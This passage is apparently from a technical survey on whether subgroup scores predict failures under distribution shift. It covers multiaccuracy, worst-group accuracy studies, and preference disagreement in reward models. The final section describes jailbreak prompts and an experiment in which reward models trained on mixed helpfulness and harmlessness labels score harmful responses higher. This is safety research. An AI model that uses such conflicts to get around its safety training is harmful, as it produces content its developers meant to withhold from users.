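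Multiaccuracy also limits error in some new populations. In a new population with density ratio $w$, the true average outcome is $\mathbb{E}_P[wY]$ and the average prediction is $\mathbb{E}_P[wp]$, as long as the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. The difference is $\mathbb{E}_P[w(Y-p)]$, which multiaccuracy keeps below $\varepsilon$ if $w$ is in $\mathcal{C}$. The developer needs no data from the new population to train the model, and one model can serve many populations. Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability. They proved that such a model's estimates are nearly as accurate as those from propensity score reweighting, a standard statistical method that estimates a separate density ratio for each new population. The model's estimates have an additional error if no function in $\mathcal{C}$ closely matches the real density ratio.

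They tested it by predicting deaths over 15 years. The training data came from a US health survey of about 20,000 adults, 27.7% of whom died in that time. A second survey supplied the new population, in which 17.6% died. An ordinary prediction model's estimate of the death rate in the new population was off by 1.1 percentage points, and a corrected version's was off by 0.5. The correction also reduced the error for 11 of 12 groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity, but for people aged 75 and over it increased the error from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

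A second experiment, on whether people had voted, showed how much the choice of $\mathcal{C}$ matters. Kim and colleagues artificially exaggerated the differences between two survey populations. A model corrected with decision trees, which group people by a series of yes-or-no questions, had small errors when the differences also followed a tree but considerable errors when they followed a smooth formula.

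All of these results concern estimated averages, and a model can get those averages right without being able to rank responses. If the two responses appear in random order, judges choose the first one half the time in every group defined by the prompt or the judge. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every comparison, so it is multiaccurate for all of those groups. Adding groups defined by the responses would reveal the problem. For instance, if judges choose the first response 60% of the time when it is the longer one, the model's prediction for that group is off by 10 points.

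Later research extended the guarantees, though their conditions are still hard to meet. In *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) applied the approach to estimates of how much a treatment helps different people. Ye and Li (2026) proved in *Multicalibration Boosting* that $\mathcal{C}$ doesn't have to contain the exact density ratio, because the extra error grows only with the distance between that ratio and the closest member of $\mathcal{C}$. They also found that correcting more and smaller groups can slightly worsen overall accuracy.

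Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extended the guarantee from averages to prediction error. With a rich enough collection of groups, the squared error in a new population is at most $3\gamma$ above the lowest possible, provided that the model's multicalibration error, which is also a squared quantity, is no more than

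$$\frac{\gamma^6}{256\,m^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of different probabilities that the model can output. For a model with ten possible outputs to be within 0.03 of the best squared error, its multicalibration error has to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. No developer could verify that, so the theorem is better evidence that the two properties are connected than a usable guarantee.

Even ordinary levels of multicalibration can require a lot of data. According to *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025), earlier efficient methods needed on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ examples, which is ten billion for an error of 0.1. Multicalibration is also difficult to measure. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) use a score that adds up a model's errors over the range of predicted probabilities where the total is largest. By their formula, a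 perfectly calibrated model that predicts about 50% for each of 100 comparisons would score up to 8 points on average by chance alone. With 10,000 comparisons, this falls to 0.8 points. They therefore give small groups less weight, so that the group with the worst result is less likely to be just the noisiest one.

### Where the guarantees stop

None of these limits covers inputs absent from the old data. If only the new comparisons include Swahili prompts, the density ratio is infinite for every one of those prompts, and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the assumption. Kern and colleagues explicitly require the ratio to be finite.

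Harder optimization can produce almost the same situation. An algorithm that fully maximized the RLHF objective would multiply the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. With $\beta$ = 0.1, if one response scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 485 million. So if the reward model's test comparisons came from the original language model, a developer could not assume a modest cap on the density ratio. The shift also favors responses that the reward model overrates, so it is closer to the worst case than a change in the mix of users would be.

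The guarantees also fail if the correct answers change. A model might be right on 95% of questions about tenancy law, each with two possible answers. If a new law reverses the correct answer to a random 10% of them, its accuracy falls to 86%, even though the questions are the same.

Preference data can have this problem even when no facts change. In the earlier example, nine in ten judges prefer the detailed answer, so a reward model that predicts 90% is correct on average. If judges who prefer short answers become equally common, the correct prediction falls to 50% for the same prompts and responses. The first limit still applies if groups are defined by judge, because only their proportions have changed, but if groups are defined by prompts and responses, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and universal adaptability no longer applies.

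Two extensions allow the answers to change, but their guarantees are weaker. Duchi and colleagues give a limit that loosens as factors missing from the data affect the loss more. Wu and colleagues define groups by outcome as well as input. They guarantee only that relabeling the model's outputs, for example by replacing every prediction of 70% with 60%, would not improve them much in the new population, so the model could still predict poorly.

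A developer also generally can't find out how much the answers have changed without collecting new judgments. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved a limit on error on the new data, with two parts. A developer can estimate the first part from labeled old data and unlabeled new data. The second part is the lowest that any single rule in a chosen class can get the sum of its error rates on the old and new data. This part is large when no single rule fits both, and estimating it generally requires labels for the new data. Earlier work had shown that some such term is unavoidable in the worst case. The limit can also be loose. If nothing has changed and the best rule is wrong 8% of the time, the second part alone is 16%.

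The first limit also doesn't cover changes inside a group. Model B's 15% error on the minority may have been measured when the group's members mostly asked about cooking, and they may now ask about immigration. The developer can apply CVaR within the group, but the resulting limit is again weak. If no example in the group becomes more than three times as likely, the limit on the group's error rises from 15% to 45%.

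### A limit is not a forecast

A model's loss can be low even when the limit on it is high. On a new mixture of the two groups, Model A could be wrong up to 60% of the time and Model B up to 15%. But if the minority stops using the product, A is wrong only 5% of the time and B 12%.

With two groups, the effect of a new mixture can be calculated exactly. If the minority's share changes from $m$ to $m'$,

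$$\text{new error} = \text{average error} + \frac{m'-m}{1-m} \times \text{subgroup gap}$$

The fraction in front of the subgroup gap corresponds to $c$, which the early-warning hypothesis predicts will be positive. When the minority grows from 10% to 50% of the data, the fraction is 0.44, and Model A's gap of 49.5 points adds 22 points of error. When the minority disappears, the fraction is −0.11, so a larger gap goes with fewer errors. Even in this simplest case, a developer should treat the gap as a bad sign only if they expect the minority to grow. There is no such formula for data that differ in other ways, so $c$ has to be estimated from experiments.

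## Do worst-group scores predict failure on new data?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from image and text classifiers, because they take little compute to train, so researchers can train thousands and test each one on several datasets. The main studies show how closely average accuracy tracks performance on new data, which limits what a subgroup score could add. They also show whether high worst-group accuracy lasts when the data change, though they did not set out to estimate $c$.

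### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on held-out examples of its training data. On most datasets the points lay close to a straight line. Models often did worse on the new data, but those with higher accuracy on the held-out examples also had higher accuracy on the new data, by a predictable amount.

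The line is straight when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the line for a new dataset subtracts 0.5 from every score. A model with 97.7% accuracy on the old data would get 93.3% on the new data, and a model with 84.1% would get 69.1%.

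| Old data | New data | Models | Variation in new accuracy that the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | A second test set collected in the same way | 219 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object | A second test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 99.5% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region only | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 88.1% |
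| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 53.6% |

These results leave little for a subgroup gap to explain. If average accuracy accounts for 99.6% of the variation, only 0.4% remains. The satellite result counts especially against the early-warning hypothesis, because a model's average accuracy on the old images was enough to predict its accuracy in its worst region several years later.

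However, the percentages are high partly because the models differ so much in quality, whereas a developer usually chooses between models of similar quality. If the models' scores covered a range one tenth as wide, with the same scatter around the line, the 99.6% would fall to about 71%. The subgroup gap might then explain some of the remaining 29%, although Miller and colleagues didn't test that.

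Other datasets showed no clear line. On Camelyon17, a tumor detection task using tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on a new one. Training with heavily altered copies of the images reduced this variation but did not remove it. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relationship. In such cases average accuracy on the original data is a poor predictor of accuracy on new data, so another measurement could be valuable.

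### When the line bends

A strong shortcut can make the relationship between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on new data nonlinear. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. The training data had a large majority group and a small minority group, and the test data had equal numbers of each. In three datasets, an irrelevant feature was correlated with the right answer (for example, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors). In the other three, one group was rare, without such a correlation.

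They found a curved relation between majority and minority accuracy, which they call a "moon shape". When there was a spurious correlation, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose over part of the range, then both rose together past a turning point. Two models on the falling part of such a curve can be like the hypothetical Models A and B, where the model with the higher average accuracy on the old data does worse when the two groups are equally common.

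To check whether the spurious correlation caused the bend, Liang and colleagues used pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars. The task was to separate things that fly from things that stay on land, and the irrelevant feature was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 pictures, split evenly between the two answers, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. They varied only the mix within those totals, such as the share of vehicles that were planes. The curve bent more when the irrelevant feature was more strongly correlated with the answer. The probit scale straightened the curves only for the datasets without a spurious correlation.

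The bend also caused errors in a method of forecasting accuracy without labels. The method measures how often pairs of models agree on the new data and uses that rate to estimate their accuracy. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, the forecasts were systematically too high, because models that have learned the same shortcut agree on wrong answers.

This is good evidence that a rising average can hide a falling minority score, but weaker evidence for the early-warning hypothesis. The new data contained the same two groups in equal numbers, so a model's accuracy on it is the mean of its two group scores. The models also lay close to a single curve, including those trained with group DRO and other robust methods. Developers need minority scores to draw this curve, but once they have tested enough models to do so, the average alone nearly determines the minority score of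 the next model of the same kind, so measuring it adds little.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

Average accuracy on the new data can also hide a reversal, where the model with the higher average does worse on one group. Suppose we test two wildlife classifiers on 100 photographs from a new camera, 70 taken in daylight and 30 in infrared. The first gets 42 of the daylight photographs and 18 of the infrared ones right, for a total of 60. The second gets 72 right in total, 63 in daylight but only 9 in infrared, half as many as the first.

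Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such subsets when nobody has labeled them. They first train many models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out examples. They then record which of the new examples each model gets right. Finally, they look for a subset of a fixed size $S$ on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the old data. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the algorithm gives each new example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

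$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}},\, \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models, with accuracies on the probit scale. The second term, scaled by $\lambda$, penalizes weights that don't add up to $S$. A correlation of 1 means the models lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. The researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

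They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. The table gives the largest subset in which they reported a reversal. "Rank correlation" uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't produce it.

| New data | Models | New examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
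| CivilComments, different demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
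| PACS, sketches after training on other styles | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking result came from the X-rays, where the correlation was −0.83 in a subset of 50,000 images, 70% of the total. In PACS the reversal barely met the threshold and covered only 250 sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues concluded that outlying models did not drive their findings. That conclusion fits the X-rays and comments but not PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. They also warn that very small selections, such as the one from PACS, may not be informative.

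The researchers compared OODSelect with two simpler ways to choose examples. Subsets chosen at random generally kept a strong positive correlation, such as 0.84 for a random 55,000 chest X-rays. Small subsets of the examples that the largest number of models got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero. The researchers take this as evidence that OODSelect finds something other than difficult or mislabeled examples.

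Given enough examples, an algorithm designed to find a negative correlation could produce one by picking those that the better models got wrong by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20%, and reported the correlation for the remaining 20%, which was about 360 models for the X-rays. Chance errors by the first group would not recur in the last. The correlation was weaker but still negative when these two groups came from different families of neural network. The algorithm also chose overlapping examples when asked for subsets of different sizes.

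The reply answers the objection that the reversals are accidental, but it doesn't establish their cause or how much harm they do. The experiment tested held-out models on the same examples, so it didn't show whether the same weakness appears in X-rays from yet another hospital. The reversal also depends on the kind of model. For models trained on general collections of images and text but not on the specific task, the correlations on the selected examples were positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution that those models may have been trained on the test images, or that both the old and the new data may have differed from their training data.

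The size of a subset also exaggerates the size of the problem. If we add 40 daylight photographs that both classifiers get right to the 30 infrared ones, the weaker classifier scores 58 out of 70 and the stronger one 49. The subset has more than doubled, but the difference is still nine photographs. An algorithm that has to select 55,000 examples can likewise include ones on which both models do equally well, so it would be wrong to infer that better models do worse on 77% of X-rays.

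Mislabeled examples could also produce a reversal, because a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Testing the most-misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because if every model gets an example wrong, the correlation will be zero whatever the reason for the errors. The X-ray collections also followed different annotation guidelines, so some apparent errors may reflect a change in what counts as the right answer. There is some evidence of a medical pattern, since one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of all images from the new hospital. That difference is real but modest, and most of the other datasets had no such information to check.

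OODSelect provides half of the evidence that the early-warning hypothesis needs. It shows that average accuracy can rank models in the wrong order on an important part of the new data, so another signal could be useful. But the method finds that part only after the new examples have labels and hundreds of models have answered them. Salaudeen and colleagues did not test whether a subgroup gap on the old data would have identified the models that later did badly. The evidence fits the abstract of the conference version, which says the usual positive correlation "can be" a result of aggregation, better than the preprint, which says it "is often" one.

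### Tests that leave the shortcut intact

Accuracy on the line may also be common because researchers test on the wrong kind of new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks change many features of the data but leave the harmful correlation in place. A shortcut then works on both the old and the new data, so models that rely on it look robust.

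Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, and many of the training images came from patients who already had one, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead. Suppose 90% of the collapsed-lung images from each of two hospitals show a tube. A model that detects only tubes would find 90% of the cases at both hospitals, even if they use different scanners and treat different patients. It would miss all the untreated patients, who are the ones a doctor most needs to find.

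The benchmark paper derives conditions under which a change in the data exposes reliance on a shortcut. It shows that these conditions eliminate "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the new data. Most of the datasets it examines from two widely used collections still show this pattern. As better tests, it recommends datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has broken the correlation between the shortcut and the label. It also advises against averaging results over several datasets, because many uninformative tests can obscure the results of a few informative ones.

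The argument weakens the case that average accuracy is all a developer needs. The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found could mean that shortcuts seldom matter, or that the tests seldom disturbed them. But noisy labels or unstable training could also scatter the models, so a missing line doesn't prove there is a shortcut. And if researchers keep only the datasets without a line, average accuracy will predict poorly on them because of that selection. Such datasets are useful for comparing how models handle a broken shortcut, but not for estimating how often shortcuts break in ordinary use. The line may still give a good forecast for a hospital whose patients and procedures resemble the old ones.

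### The same group with different members

Worst-group accuracy is meant to be the more cautious measure, but its mathematical guarantee covers new mixtures of the same groups, not changes within a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested the effect of such changes in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

The minority group in CelebA is blond men. The training data included only blond men without glasses, and the models were tested on blond men with glasses. In a second dataset, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digits' color was a misleading cue. The training images were unchanged, but one minority group was rotated by 90 degrees in the test. All five training methods compared use group labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

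| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | Colored digits, original | Colored digits, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual expansion from a balanced dataset (PDE) | 91.0 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| Training on blended images (LISA) | 89.3 | 60.6 | 73.3 | 42.9 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data (DFR) | 80.7 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

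On the original CelebA, PDE had the highest worst-group accuracy. On the changed version it came fourth out of five, although its results varied a lot between runs. Average accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points for any method, because blond men are a small part of the data, so a developer who watched only the average would hardly have noticed the change.

The digits give a cleaner comparison than CelebA because their training data stayed the same. For CelebA, the researchers had to change the training group too, so the models in the two columns learned from different images. Four of the methods scored within one point of each other on the original digits, but their scores ranged from 42.9% to 71.8% after the rotation. Worst-group accuracy on the original digits therefore gave almost no indication of which of those four would still score well after the rotation. It did identify the weakest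 method, since last-layer retraining came last on both datasets before and after the change.

Jo and colleagues' own method performed best on the changed data. During training, it shifts the network's internal representation of each image slightly in whatever direction raises the loss most, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups. This prepares the network for changes within groups, so the method's advantage when they occur is unsurprising. But the original scores didn't show that advantage, since the method was slightly behind PDE on the original CelebA and almost 16 points ahead on the changed version.

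The drop is sometimes small. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained with waterfowl on land and tested on seabirds on land. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell about two points, from 94.1% to 91.7%, once mislabeled birds in the original test were corrected. Before the correction, the original score was 90.6%, which made accuracy appear to rise slightly. Seabirds probably resemble other waterbirds more than rotated digits resemble upright ones. How well a group score predicts accuracy on new data depends on how much the group changes, which the score does not measure.

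### Other measures and unseen groups

A model with a good worst-group score can still do poorly on another measure. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on a test set that gave every group equal weight. But in the datasets the paper plotted, worst-group accuracy had a strong negative correlation with worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct.

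Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the two groups are the sick and the healthy.

| | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 60% | 57% |
| Eager model | 85 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80% | 32% |

The eager model does better on its worst group because it misses fewer sick patients, but two thirds of its alarms are false. The model may have learned nothing new about the disease, since lowering the threshold for an alarm has the same effect. The negative correlation is therefore not evidence that high worst-group accuracy causes failure on unfamiliar data. But the sign of $c$ can depend on which failures a developer counts. A smaller subgroup gap could, for example, predict more false alarms.

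The same benchmark also contains some of the better evidence for the early-warning hypothesis. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training a model without using group labels. One rule picks the point with the highest average accuracy, and another picks the point where accuracy on the worst class, such as "sick" or "healthy", is highest. They measured how far each choice fell short of the best worst-group accuracy the model had reached during training. Over six datasets, the average shortfall was 15.0 points for the average-accuracy rule and 1.8 points for the worst-class rule. Accuracy on broad classes therefore helped reveal failures in narrower groups, even without labels for those groups.

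That is prediction only slightly beyond the measured group. The narrower groups are parts of the classes, so low accuracy on a small group directly lowers its class's score. The test data were also of the same kind as the data used to choose the stopping point. On a dataset of cats and dogs in different settings, the advantage almost disappeared, with shortfalls of 1.9 and 1.5 points.

The results were less encouraging for groups absent from the training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers balanced the data used to train each network's final classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation and by 11.9 points where it was unequal class sizes. On datasets whose test groups had not appeared in training, it fell by 0.4 points. These were different datasets, so the experiment did not test the same model on both familiar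 and unfamiliar groups. Still, a developer who has raised a low score by rebalancing known groups has little reason to expect better results on unknown ones.

Bell and colleagues used results from this benchmark to test whether worst-group accuracies on different datasets are correlated. Across training methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had only a mild positive correlation with that on CelebA, and a negative correlation with that on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied settings. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

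Bell and colleagues measured how much a spurious correlation contributes to the difficulty of each dataset. Their measure, $K$, is high when a model trained to give small groups more weight assigns much higher probability to the correct answers in the worst group than an ordinary model does. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. For most of the datasets they examined, agreement was stronger with datasets that had similar values of $K$, but this did not hold for MultiNLI.

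This fits the requirement that the same flaw must cause both the low subgroup score and the later failure. Methods that do well on one dataset tend to do well on the other when shortcuts make both difficult to a similar degree. If the second dataset is difficult for another reason, methods that score higher on the first may do worse on the second. However, calculating $K$ requires labeled groups in both datasets, which a developer doesn't have for situations the model hasn't yet encountered.

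## Is a low minority score a fault in the model or only disagreement?

A classifier that labels a photograph of a gull as a landbird is wrong no matter who judges it, but there may be no such fact about which of two answers is better. When judges want different things, a reward model that gives each answer a single score will mispredict some of their preferences, even if it is larger and has unlimited data. A developer who sees a low minority score therefore needs a way to tell whether it comes from this disagreement or from a flaw in what the model has learned.

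### Three causes of a low score

Apart from chance, a reward model can score badly on a preference subgroup for three reasons. The group may want something different from the majority, the training data may include too few of the group's comparisons, or the model may rely on a shortcut that fails for that group.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) similarly divides a group's errors into noise, variance and bias. Noise is error that even the best possible rule would make with the information available. Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. Bias is error that a model makes consistently, whichever sample it learns from. Real conflict acts as noise if the reward model doesn't know who is judging, scarce data mainly cause variance, and a shortcut causes bias. The match is imperfect, since a shortcut may persist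 because the data lack exceptions to it.

A developer can tell the causes apart by what happens in a few tests.

| Test | Real conflict | Too little data | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask several judges from each group about the same pairs | The groups reliably choose differently | The groups mostly agree | The groups mostly agree |
| Retrain on different samples of the data | Same errors | Different errors | Same errors |
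| Add more comparisons in the same proportions | Little change | Score rises | Little change |
| Tell the reward model who is judging | Score rises sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Edit the suspected cue and keep the substance | Ranking changes only if the judges' choices do | No consistent change | Ranking changes although the judges' choices don't |

Developers can estimate the effect of more data before they collect any, by training on smaller samples. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error fits a curve of the form

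$$\text{error}(n) = k\,n^{-s} + e_\infty$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples from the group, $k$ and $s$ describe how fast the error falls, and $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a group's error falls from 40% to 30% when its data quadruple, and to 25% when they quadruple again. The curve is heading for 20%, so scarce data caused half of the original error. The other half could come from conflict or from a shortcut. Chen and colleagues caution that this remainder is hard to estimate at practical sample sizes, and that noise and bias are hard to separate.

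Several judgments of the same pair would help, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets have one judge per pair or publish only a consensus. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people judged every pair. The judges disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In a sample the researchers classified by hand, length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors such as false statements played a part in only 14% and 24%. These split decisions don't identify stable groups, since someone who prefers the short answer to one question may prefer the long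 answer to the next.

Users often disagree about length, which makes some tests for shortcuts harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues collected Arena comparisons in which the longer, more heavily formatted answer lost. If 60% of users prefer the longer of two equally good answers, the cases in which it lost all come from the other 40%, and a reward model that perfectly predicts the majority's choice scores zero on them. The low scores on that set may therefore partly reflect users' differing tastes.

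Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and discard real disagreement as error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels that contradict the recorded ranking of two responses, and treats only differences over how much better the chosen response is as disagreement. If the recorded ranking came from a majority vote, this kind of filter would remove the minority's view.

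### One score for people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a judgment but is missing from the data the reward model sees. In its example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money. The hidden context here is the user's income. In other cases it can be the instructions a judge followed, or even the day of the week.

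A numerical example shows how the minority loses. Suppose 80% of judges choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.65, and the other 20% choose B with probability 0.95. The reward model sees only the pooled judgments, in which the probability of choosing A is

$$0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.53$$

It therefore gives A a lead of $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. Another approach is to work out the lead that each group's own choices imply, and average those:

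$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.495 - 0.589 \approx -0.09$$

This average favors B because the minority's preference is much stronger. A reward model that ranks A first matches 65% of the majority's judgments but only 5% of the minority's, even though it uses no shortcut and fits the pooled data perfectly.

B isn't automatically the right choice. The second calculation assumes that people who choose more consistently also care more, but someone can have a very consistent preference about something trivial. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless argues for the average. Choices reveal only the differences between a person's scores, so adding ten to all of one person's scores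 wouldn't change her choices. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores gives a ranking that stays the same after such changes. It takes this to rule out the max-min approach of Chakraborty and colleagues.

No method can learn the average from anonymous judgments. A pooled probability of 0.53 would also arise if every judge were nearly indifferent and chose A 53% of the time. Asking each person to judge the same pair again, independently of their first answer, would distinguish the two cases, because people would repeat their choice about 62% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one. Shirali and colleagues designed a correction to DPO that uses pairs of judgments by the same person.

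Conflict also complicates the test of the early-warning hypothesis, which compares reward models with the same average accuracy but different subgroup gaps. If the minority in the example made up 25% of judges, the pooled probability would be 0.5. A model that ranked A first would score 65% on the majority and 5% on the minority, and one that ranked B first would score 35% and 95%. Both would average 50%, so their subgroup gaps would be 45 and −45 points, but the models would differ only in which group's preference they matched. Researchers who want the gap to measure flaws would have to exclude such comparisons.

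### Training as an election

With more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks them by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average share of wins against all the responses:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers $a$ to $b$. Training stops improving the fit when each response's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual wins. The proof requires unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and every pair to be compared equally often. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social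 Choice* (2026) still treats Borda count as the rule that RLHF approximates.

Borda count can pick a different winner from majority rule. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two. But red wins seven individual comparisons and blue only six, so a reward model would score red highest. This also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three blue supporters pretended to like red least, red would drop to four wins and blue would come first.

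The outcome also depends on which responses the developer collects. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups have different favorites, and a third response is nobody's favorite. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the two favorites, although nobody's preferences have changed. A change in data collection alone can therefore raise or lower a minority's score.

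Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction people can lose in the worst case. They measured satisfaction from 0 to 1 and assumed that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, the Borda winner always achieves at least 16% of the highest possible average satisfaction. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 39% when there are many responses. In the hardest cases, a small minority cares a great deal about one response and the majority cares slightly about the others, in proportions that make every comparison come out even, so the data make all the responses look equally good. RLHF can do far worse than 16% when it includes the usual penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

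### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

The most direct evidence that hidden conflict can affect safety comes from an experiment on jailbreaks. These are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of choices gets no information about which standard each judge applied.

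At first the models could infer the standard from the prompt, because the judges who assessed harm had mostly seen prompts that invited harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

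They also tested a remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every response, and predicts that judges prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

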